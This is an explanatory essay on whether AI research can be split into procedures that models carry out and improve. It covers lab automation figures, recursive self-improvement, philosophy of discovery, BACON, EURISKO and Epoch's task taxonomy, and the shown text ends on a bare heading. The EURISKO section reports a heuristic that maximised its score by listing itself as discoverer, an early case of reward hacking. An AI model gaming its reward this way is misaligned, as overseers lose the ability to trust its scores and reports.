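# Can AI research be broken into fixed skills and workflows that models carry out and improve themselves?

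## What it would mean to turn AI research into a procedure

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People did all of it for most of the field's history, but companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now hand a growing part of it to their own models. The use of AI systems to do this work in place of people is usually called AI R&D automation. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 uses the term in much the same sense.

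A procedure is a set of instructions complete enough that someone with no intuition for the subject could follow them and get the result. Some AI research already looks like this. It is harder to say how much more of it could, and whether a model that follows the instructions could also write better ones. People often answer one of these two questions and think they have answered the other.

### How companies make a frontier model

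A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and making the model means finding good values for them.

The work starts with data. Staff gather text and code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. *Understanding AI*, an introduction to the subject, points out that this is much harder than copying websites. In pre-training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. The model learns from examples of good answers, then attempts tasks, and the training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Throughout, staff run evaluations,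 which test what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. At the end, someone decides whether to release it.

People work at every stage, mostly on changes to the recipe. A full training run is far too expensive to use as an experiment, so researchers test ideas on small models and apply the ones that work to the large one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps an improvement requires: designing it, writing evaluations to judge it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching the bugs and integrating it into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

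Models have been part of this process for some time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Companies were already using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, jobs that once needed human judgement. One participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

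### Engineering, research, and how well someone has specified the task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. The division roughly matches two job titles at the large companies, research engineer and research scientist, though Toner and colleagues note that the two jobs overlap.

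For automation, whether a task is well specified matters more than whether it is called research or engineering. In a well-specified task, someone has set the goal and the measure of success before the work starts. In open-ended research, the researcher must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. Anthropic illustrates the range with the work its staff take on as they gain seniority. A new employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. All three tasks could be engineering, but only the first comes with a measure of success.

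An experiment can also be entirely well specified. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people on work of this kind, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when the task is to choose the goal. Researchers often call that judgement research taste, meaning a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach.

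Published tests mostly use well-specified tasks. Toner and colleagues describe "messy" tasks, which have imprecise specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. Few benchmarks include messy tasks because they are expensive to score, so high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model can do the messy part of the job.

### The working vocabulary

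An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, until it finishes a task. For example, when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix.

The *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is the code around the model that controls its tools, memory, search and instructions. In a case like the crash, the harness passes the model's commands to the cluster and returns the output.

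A *skill* is a reusable written procedure, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. For example, a skill might explain how to restart a failed training run from its last saved copy and include the script for doing so. A *workflow* is a fixed sequence of steps, each with a defined input and output, in which an agent carries out skills. A debugging workflow might be to read the log, reproduce the fault, patch the code, and run the tests.

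A *verifier* is whatever determines whether a result is good. It may be a test, a proof checker, a model, a person, or a score on held-out data (data withheld from the system being tested). For a crashing job, the verifier is about as simple as possible, because the job either keeps running or crashes.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round. For example, a model might find a better way of training models, and its more capable successor might then find a better way still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes the idea in nearly these terms. AISI uses the phrase only for the fully automated case, with no human intervention needed. A laboratory where one person still signed off each round could therefore have Conitzer's chain of ever-better systems and fail AISI's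 definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical and asks what the "self" is. The question is fair because the thing that improves might be the model's parameters, the harness, a folder of skills or the company's whole codebase, and an improvement to one of these need not carry over to the others.

### Three claims that people run together

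Talk of "automating AI research" usually contains three separate claims.

- The division claim: AI research breaks down into repeatable steps that someone could write out.
- The execution claim: models can carry out those steps.
- The improvement claim: models can make the steps themselves better, and can train successors stronger than they are.

People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is good evidence for the execution claim, at least for coding. It is only indirect evidence for the improvement claim, because people may have chosen what the code was for.

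The same source makes the best case for the division claim. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. The company argues that most progress in between is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the rest. Toner and colleagues report that some people think the tasks AI is now taking over are systematically easier to delineate, describe and assess than the others. If they are right, fast progress on those tasks only brings the field sooner to the tasks that are harder to automate.

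The improvement claim could also be true while the division claim is false. A model might learn to do research as an apprentice does, from many examples, without anyone writing the method down. It is easier to picture the division claim being true and the improvement claim false, and a hypothetical project shows how that could happen.

### An invented example: testing a learning-rate schedule

During training, the program changes the parameters by a small step each time. If θ stands for the parameters and *g* for the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, then each update is

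θ_new = θ_old − η_t × g

where η_t is the learning rate at step *t*. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable. If it is too low, training crawls. Teams therefore vary the rate over the run according to a schedule. Suppose a team's present schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve from start to finish, and someone proposes holding it at its peak for the first 80% of the run and then dropping it in a straight line to zero. With *T* steps in all, the rate in that last stretch is

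η_t = η_max × (T − t) / (0.2 T)

which equals the peak rate at the 80% mark and zero at the end. The team could write the test down like this:

1. Code both schedules and check the rates they produce at the start, at the 80% mark and at the end.
2. On a small model, search for the best peak rate for each schedule separately, so that neither has an unfair handicap.
3. Train five models with each schedule, changing only the random starting point.
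4. Compare the average error on held-out data.
5. Repeat at two larger model sizes.
6. Adopt the new schedule if its advantage is larger than the random variation at every size.

A competent student or an agent working overnight could follow these steps. Each step has an input and an output, and step 6 is a verifier. For this project, the division claim is true, and the execution claim very likely is too.

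Suppose the new schedule passes, and the company's next model reaches the same quality with 2% less computing. This saves the company money, but the new model will run the six steps no better than its predecessor, which already ran them correctly, so the improvement is not recursive. Each search also leaves less to find. If the next search over schedules saves 1%, the one after that half a percent, and so on, the total savings will level off at about 4% however many rounds the agent completes.

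To get further, some system would have to notice that schedules have stopped mattering and the training data is now the problem, or that results at the sizes in step 5 are misleading about the full-sized model. Acting on either would mean changing the procedure, which an agent that only follows the six steps has no reason to do. The score in step 6 would not show that a change was needed.

People who expect fast progress can reasonably reply that laboratories run many projects, so there is some feedback even when each workflow is fixed. Savings of 2% or 3% on individual projects, added up over hundreds of them, free computing power for more experiments, which find more savings. Whether this feedback amounts to much depends on whether the gains from each round grow faster than the difficulty of finding the next ones, which can't be determined by studying a single workflow.

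### Why forecasters care

The classic argument that self-improvement might matter a great deal comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that SuperintelligenceRecord, an online register of such forecasts, lists as wrong in its entry *I. J. Good*. The missed date does little to weaken the argument. A larger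 weakness is that Good starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, which assumes the improvement claim, and he doesn't estimate how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to build. Today's forecasts depend on those quantities. If only the division and execution claims hold, AI research speeds up until it is limited by the work people still have to do. If the improvement claim holds too, and the gains compound, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months. Governments would need to prepare quite differently for the two cases.

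### What agents do in the laboratories at the end of 2026

According to AISI, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. An OpenAI employee similarly told Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

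By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In September the company declared that it had its "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still needed supervision. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

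OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes uneven results. According to Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Coding is supposed to be agents' strongest skill, so these results don't fit a simple ranking in which engineering is easy and research is hard.

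Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Anthropic did not find Claude operating with full autonomy in any of the work it measured. The index is based on roughly 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude assigned the grades, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

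## Arguments over whether discovery can follow rules

People still set the direction of most research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether they will always have to depends partly on whether anyone can write down a method for having new ideas. Philosophers of science argued about this long before computers existed, and in the 1970s and 1980s AI researchers tried to settle it by building programs that made discoveries.

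### The case that discovery has no procedure

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, divided discovery into three parts: having a "happy thought", developing it until it ties the known facts together, and testing the result. He believed that rules could guide the development and testing but not the happy thought, though he added that only a prepared mind has one.

Karl Popper separated conceiving theories from testing them more sharply in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he held that the act of conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it. Logic applies afterwards, when scientists work out what the idea implies and test it. Popper did not deny that ideas have causes or that people could study them, but he considered that study a job for psychologists.

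Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that skilled people know more than they can tell. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each wobble, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Physicists can write down the formula, but most cyclists have never seen it, and people don't learn to ride by reading it. He thought scientific judgement worked the same way. A young researcher picks up a sense of which results to distrust by working beside someone who already has it, and a manual can't replace that apprenticeship. If he was right, a written skill can describe at most part of what a good AI researcher does.

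### Simon's reply: discovery is a search

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI, thought both the mystery and the pessimism were overdone. *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (Simon, 1977; first published in 1973) begins by calling it odd that Popper, in the first tenth of a book called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, says no such logic exists.

Simon treated discovery as ordinary problem solving. A problem has a starting state, a goal, and a set of operators, or moves that turn one state into another. The problem space is every state the moves can reach. In chess, the states are arrangements of pieces and the operators are legal moves. The space is usually far too large to search completely, so the solver relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that tend to lead towards the goal but don't guarantee reaching it. One heuristic is to compare the present state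 with the goal and pick a move that reduces the difference. Heuristic search is a "logic" of discovery only in a loose sense, but some heuristics work better than others, so they can be studied and improved.

Simon, in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), later said that scientists search several spaces at once: possible hypotheses, observations, instruments and ways of representing the problem. He explained flashes of insight as recognition. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed that mould was destroying the bacteria in his dish because he knew what the dish ought to look like. Good scientists follow up a surprise in a regular way, first finding out exactly when it happens and then looking for the mechanism.

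Simon also advised researchers to pick a problem whose answer somebody would care about and for which they have a "secret weapon", such as a tool their rivals lack. This is sensible, but a person still has to judge what others will care about. Simon called science a gambling game and admitted that his rules guaranteed nothing.

### BACON and the planets

Simon and his colleagues tested the theory by writing programs. The best known, BACON, took its name from Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who hoped to make discovery nearly mechanical. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004), lists the main rules of its first version:

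- If a quantity has the same value in every case, assume that it is constant.
- If two quantities are linearly related in every case, assume that the relation always holds.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, compute their product and see whether that is constant.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio and see whether that is constant.

These are enough to find Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Let *D* be a planet's distance from the sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* the time it takes to go round, in years. With modern figures, the search runs like this:

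| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes *D/P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D²/P*. That product rises as *D/P* falls, so the program multiplies the two to get *D³/P²*, which is the same for every planet.

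Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that a later version of BACON also found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. The next version could introduce a property that nobody had measured. Given only the names of some wires and batteries and the currents they produced, it assigned each wire a number that physicists would recognise as its conductance. Alai objects that this number labels the cause of a regularity without describing it, and compares this to saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

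*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people were given Kepler's data without being told what the numbers represented. Four found his planetary law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to those of the BACON program. This supports Simon's view that searching data for a law is ordinary thinking, and suggests that the search was not what made Kepler's achievement rare.

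Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, objected that BACON had found only laws people already knew. He preferred programs such as GOLEM, which in 1991 found new rules for predicting part of a protein's structure from its sequence. Scientists would not call these rules a theory, and Alai replies that they failed in about 20% of cases and explained nothing.

### EURISKO and the trillion-credit fleet

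BACON's rules never changed, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that could discover new heuristics as well as new facts. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes the result. Each concept in EURISKO was a record with labelled slots, one of which held a score for how useful the concept had been. The program picked a topic and then a task, applied the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded what happened. Heuristics were records too, so one heuristic could modify another.

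EURISKO's most famous success came in a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a space fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat encoded the game by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the design, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules that guided the next alterations. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet.

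Lenat put the credit at about 60% his and 40% EURISKO's. After each night's run, he deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He also said that the winning ideas were loopholes in the game's rules. One exploited a rule with no counterpart in real combat, under which a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight on as before.

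EURISKO's self-improvement had mixed results. The program once generalised a heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or", found the result useless, and added a rule against making that kind of change, which was a small but real improvement in method. But another heuristic reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Lenat had to put part of the code where the heuristics could not change it. EURISKO's changes to its own control code always caused bugs.

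### Who chose the representation?

BACON was given two clean columns of numbers, whereas Kepler had to decide for himself to compare distance and period, and he also spent years on musical harmonies and nested geometric solids. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this difference their main criticism of BACON and similar programs in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*. They argued that a program gives a distorted picture of thinking if it leaves out the step of forming a representation, which people had done by hand for these programs. They also denied that adding a separate module to prepare the data would fix the problem, because in their view making sense of a situation and reasoning about it are one process.

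The best evidence for their side may come from STAHL, another program by Simon's group, which used descriptions of chemical reactions to work out what substances are made of. When the descriptions followed the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, STAHL concluded that charcoal contains phlogiston. When they followed the oxygen theory, it gave the modern answers. The program used the same rules both times, so the chemical theory came from whoever wrote the descriptions.

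Lenat reached a similar conclusion about his own work. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he wrote with Brown, gives representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. AM, EURISKO's predecessor, explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short programs in the language LISP, each of which defined a mathematical concept. It did well because LISP fits mathematics so closely that a small change to one useful definition often produces another. Once the definitions grew to half a page, the changes stopped producing anything useful. Heuristics were even longer, many with conditions or actions of more than a page, and random changes to them produced rubbish. Progress came after Lenat's team broke the heuristics into many small slots and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Lenat also saw a limit in simulators, since a program that experiments in one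 built on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

Today's models have partly escaped this objection. Nobody hand-codes the concepts inside a language model, and an agent can read raw logs and decide which numbers to compare. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that a deeper form of the problem remains. Models inherit their concepts from training data, people supply the tasks and the standard of success, and the models then search within those limits. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing lasting new concepts the vocabulary gap, and they define what such a concept would have to do. Take a family of tasks, and let L(*f*) be the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that a system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it finds none. Write L′(*f*) for the same length once the new concept π is available, and L(π) for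 the cost of defining π. The first condition is

L(π) + Σ L′(*f*) < Σ L(*f*)

So a concept that takes 20 symbols to define and shortens ten solutions from 12 symbols each to 5 meets the first condition, because 20 + 50 is less than 120. The second condition is that some tasks that were impossible within the budget become possible. But even one such task makes the total length without the concept infinite and the first comparison meaningless, so it is best to apply the first condition only to tasks that the system could already solve.

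Programs can already form new concepts in a limited way. DreamCoder solves small programming tasks, turns recurring fragments into named functions, and uses those functions to solve more tasks, though people supply both the tasks and the scoring. Cao and Yang think that knowing which concepts to keep is harder than forming them. They call this problem the verifier gap and argue that the value of an idea like entropy may show only in questions that nobody could ask before the idea existed.

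Their main thought experiment is less convincing. They ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics would invent the concept of number after looking at five apples and seven chairs, and say that no current system would. But very few people would either, since nearly everyone who uses numbers learned them from someone else. A fairer test is whether a model that already knows a field can add a concept that other researchers find useful.

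### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs. Gillies's objection to BACON, that it only rediscovered what people already knew, no longer applies to machines in general. The results also make it hard to argue that good ideas need something no mechanism has.

However, they came in a favourable field. Cao and Yang point out that AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is formal and automatic and takes few resources. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a program called a proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line and confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

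A procedure for checking an idea is very different from a procedure for having one. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors from 8,633 alone takes a search. The same is true of proofs, on a much larger scale. With a proof checker and unlimited time, discovery would be mechanical, because a program could write out every possible proof, shortest first, and check each one until one passed. But even with only ten options at each step, a fifty-step proof is one of 10⁵⁰ candidates, too many for any computer ever to get through. Mathematicians have long had this method, which works in principle, but it lacked a good way to choose where to search, which the systems of 2026 evidently have.

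This supports Simon's view more than Popper's. It also weakens the argument about fixed representations, at least for mathematics. A proof checker fixes the language of the proof, but a prover can define new objects in it, and a hard proof may depend on defining the right ones. The checker can't show whether a definition is useful beyond the proof, or whether the theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a great conjecture. People had picked out the famous problems long before any AI system worked on them. The results are therefore strong evidence that machines can have original ideas about a problem someone has stated, but much weaker evidence that they can find such problems themselves.

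### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Polanyi's argument applied directly to BACON, because its programmers typed in every rule it used. It applies much less directly to a trained model. The makers of a language model write down the full training procedure, but not what the model learns, and the finished model can do things that neither it nor its makers can explain. After enough examples, a model might predict from the shape of an error curve that a training run is about to fail, much as a cyclist feels a wobble. So even if Polanyi was right that a manual can't fully convey a skill, we can't conclude much from that about whether a trained model can learn it.

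A written skill therefore need not contain everything required to carry it out. For example, the instruction "Stop the run if the curve looks unhealthy" only helps a reader who already knows what healthy curves look like. So when a model succeeds with a one-page skill, most of the know-how may be in the model.

Training still falls short of apprenticeship because a model learns from things that leave a record, such as papers, code and scored attempts. Research groups leave much thinner records of the ideas they dropped after a conversation, or of why a senior colleague distrusted a graph. Learning from scored attempts also requires a way to measure success. Cao and Yang distinguish success that is slow to measure, as in a drug trial, from success for which no measure exists yet. Much of the judgement in AI research seems slow to measure, since a company usually learns within a few years whether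 a direction succeeded. A model could learn from such outcomes, but each one takes years to arrive and there are few of them.

### Is AI research mostly perspiration?

Anthropic argues that AI research can speed up a great deal even if models never learn this kind of judgement. It describes most progress as incremental and, citing Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, says that the perspiration is becoming automated. On its cautious reading, people still choose the direction, and each person steers far more work than before. On its bolder reading, models lack research taste only for now and will acquire it, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Some early measurements by Anthropic point toward the bolder reading, but the company says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce research taste.

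The company itself raises the main objection, that choosing the problem may matter most. Edison's percentages describe effort, which is a poor guide to value. Ten thousand well-run experiments are worth very little if they address the wrong problem, as they might in the learning-rate example.

Even the value of more routine research work is uncertain. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026 that expects automation to matter a great deal, imagines a laboratory with 800 people looking for small gains and 200 exploring new paradigms. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the figure that such laboratories improve their efficiency by about 400% a year. If gains grew in proportion to staff, ten times as many researchers would raise that to 4,000%. The essay calls this unlikely because people may already have been finding most of the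 worthwhile gains, in which case the figure might rise to 800%, or only to 480%. It describes models as weakest at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but questions whether that matters when one brilliant researcher can direct many automated junior researchers.

Direction and labour can replace each other to some extent, though both sides tend to treat them as separate. Suppose that a good researcher's hunches succeed one time in five, and a model's one time in fifty. The model needs ten times as many attempts for each success. If agents make each attempt ten times cheaper, the researcher's better taste no longer saves any money. But if each attempt needs a large training run, most of the cost is computing, which does not become cheaper when an agent writes the code, so better taste still saves about as much money as before.

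Anthropic's argument is strong for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but its critics have the better case for ideas whose value shows only in full-size models. EURISKO didn't need a good player's experience because a simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. When Lenat moved on to designing computer chips, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, which was often enough for the program to be useful. Lenat wrote that if the rate had been one in a billion, the task would not have been suitable for automation in the 1980s.

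## Dividing an AI researcher's job into tasks

Whether making many attempts can compensate for weaker judgement depends on how much of a researcher's job is making attempts and how much is judgement. Answering that requires a list of what researchers do. Economists have long used such lists for other occupations, mostly to estimate which jobs new technology will change.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

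The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. In *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, focuses on tasks rather than occupations because technology has transformed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either occupation.

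Much of this research uses O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills they involve. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most rely heavily on it. Researchers typically rate AI's effect on individual tasks, skills or job vacancies, then combine the ratings into a figure for the whole occupation. In a simple version, *w*ᵢ is the share of working time that goes to task *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if AI can do the task and 0 if it can't. The share of the job that AI can do is then

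A = Σ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ

The sum is meaningful only if each task is narrow enough to score clearly as 1 or 0. The tasks in O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, the entry closest to an AI researcher, are too broad for that. The entry lists 15 tasks for an occupation that employed 40,300 people in 2024. One is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Others include maintaining network hardware, taking part in staffing decisions and monitoring budgets. None of the 15 mentions an experiment or a dataset, and the only training mentioned is that of subordinates. PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use to build models, is listed under database query software.

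In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho object that almost everything an AI engineer does involves computer software, so a single rating for working with software would have to cover both repairing a broken export button and deciding what a team should build next quarter. If AI learned to do all the repairs but make none of the decisions, the rating would land in the middle, and a forecaster would learn very little from it.

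### Where researchers' time goes

For Epoch's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how their work divides into tasks. They described a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and interpreting the results. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, though their accounts suggested that this part takes little time. Owen could not estimate the hours it takes, because people also plan while they design experiments and study other work. Coding and debugging took much longer than planning and remained a core part of the job even as researchers became more senior.

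Owen then showed the researchers tasks from tests still under development. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure its performance. Another was to fix a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight researchers thought that AI that could do such tasks alone would automate a substantial fraction of their hours. One of the six, who had once spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, estimated 60%. A more sceptical researcher thought that automating the attention task would save hours or days in a project lasting months.

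That sceptic also pointed out that the worst bugs don't produce an error message. The program runs but produces mathematically wrong numbers. "Debugging" therefore covers at least two tasks, fixing bugs that produce an error message and finding bugs that don't, and AI might master one years before the other.

Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to do the test tasks. They were too cautious, since two years later OpenAI was giving its agents research tasks that take a skilled person days. But all eight expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, and so far it has.

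### Epoch's task list

Denain, Kwon and Ho published their proposal in June 2026 because they worried that forecasters were "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Forecasters often extend a trend in computing power, or in the length of the software tasks that AI can finish, until it reaches a level they associate with automated research. But fine-tuning a small, old model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. A full list of tasks would let forecasters see which parts of the job a benchmark covers and which parts nobody is measuring.

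A later test by Epoch AI gives some support to this worry. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the group tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Epoch's staff study AI companies and don't build frontier models, so the result may not apply to the laboratories that do.

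The list contains more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training runs, evaluations, hardware and the systems that serve finished models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, how models behave once in use, and other people's work.
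- Communicate: findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each category has subcategories with their own inputs and outputs. Under "Run", for example, monitoring a training run is separate from keeping a large computing cluster healthy. Epoch considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, from pre-training to inference, but decided against it partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would then appear several times.

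To decide how finely to divide the work, Denain and colleagues asked of each task whether it had parts that AI would plausibly take over at very different times. If it did, they split it. They made finer divisions around tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

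| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do all of it, and AI adds nothing. |
| 1 | People do it and occasionally use AI to look something up, brainstorm or polish a text. |
| 2 | A person mostly drives and reviews everything, but AI makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better. |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
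| 4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

The step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most to a working researcher, because at level 4 AI takes over joining the pieces of the work. Level 4 also matches almost exactly the definition of Claude "leading" a task in Anthropic's index.

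Epoch calls its own ratings quite subjective and suggests that companies could replace them with internal tests.

### One small experiment in ten tasks

This invented project illustrates the scale. A team notices that its model makes arithmetic mistakes in long answers. Someone suggests post-training it on 2,000 worked examples that include a check after each calculation. For comparison, the team will train a second copy on the same examples with the checks removed. The hours are what a person might need without AI. The ratings are rough guesses for late 2026 and do not come from Epoch.

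| Task | Category | Hours | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose arithmetic slips as the problem to work on | Decide | 2 | 1 |
| Design the comparison | Design | 3 | 2 |
| Write the examples | Build | 12 | 4 |
| Remove examples that overlap with the test questions | Build | 3 | 4 |
| Adapt the training code | Build | 8 | 4 |
| Launch the training runs and restart any that crash | Run | 5 | 4 |
| Score both models on held-out questions | Run | 2 | 5 |
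| Read the answers to find out why the scores differ | Analyze | 3 | 3 |
| Write up the result | Communicate | 1 | 4 |
| Decide whether the next model's training should include the examples | Decide | 1 | 1 |

Scoring gets a 5 because a script can do nearly all of it. Looking after the runs gets a 4 because OpenAI's agents still fail too many checks on training runs to work unsupervised.

The six tasks with a rating of 4 or 5 take up 31 of the 40 hours. If *a*ᵢ is 1 for those tasks and 0 for the rest, AI can do about 78% of the job. If every task counts equally, the figure is 60%.

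The equal count also depends on how someone divides the work. If a colleague split "adapt the training code" into five smaller coding tasks, each rated 4, ten of the fourteen tasks would be rated 4 or above, and the automated share would rise to 71% even though no AI system had improved. Epoch's splitting rule offers some protection against this. It would keep the five coding tasks together because AI would probably take them all over at about the same time.

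The rule suggests dividing up the reading of the answers. An agent can easily sort the remaining errors into types and count them. It is harder to judge whether the model has learned to check its work or only to write longer answers, which might help for a different reason. But applying the rule requires guessing when AI will be able to do each part, and forecasters want the list because they don't know that.

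### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

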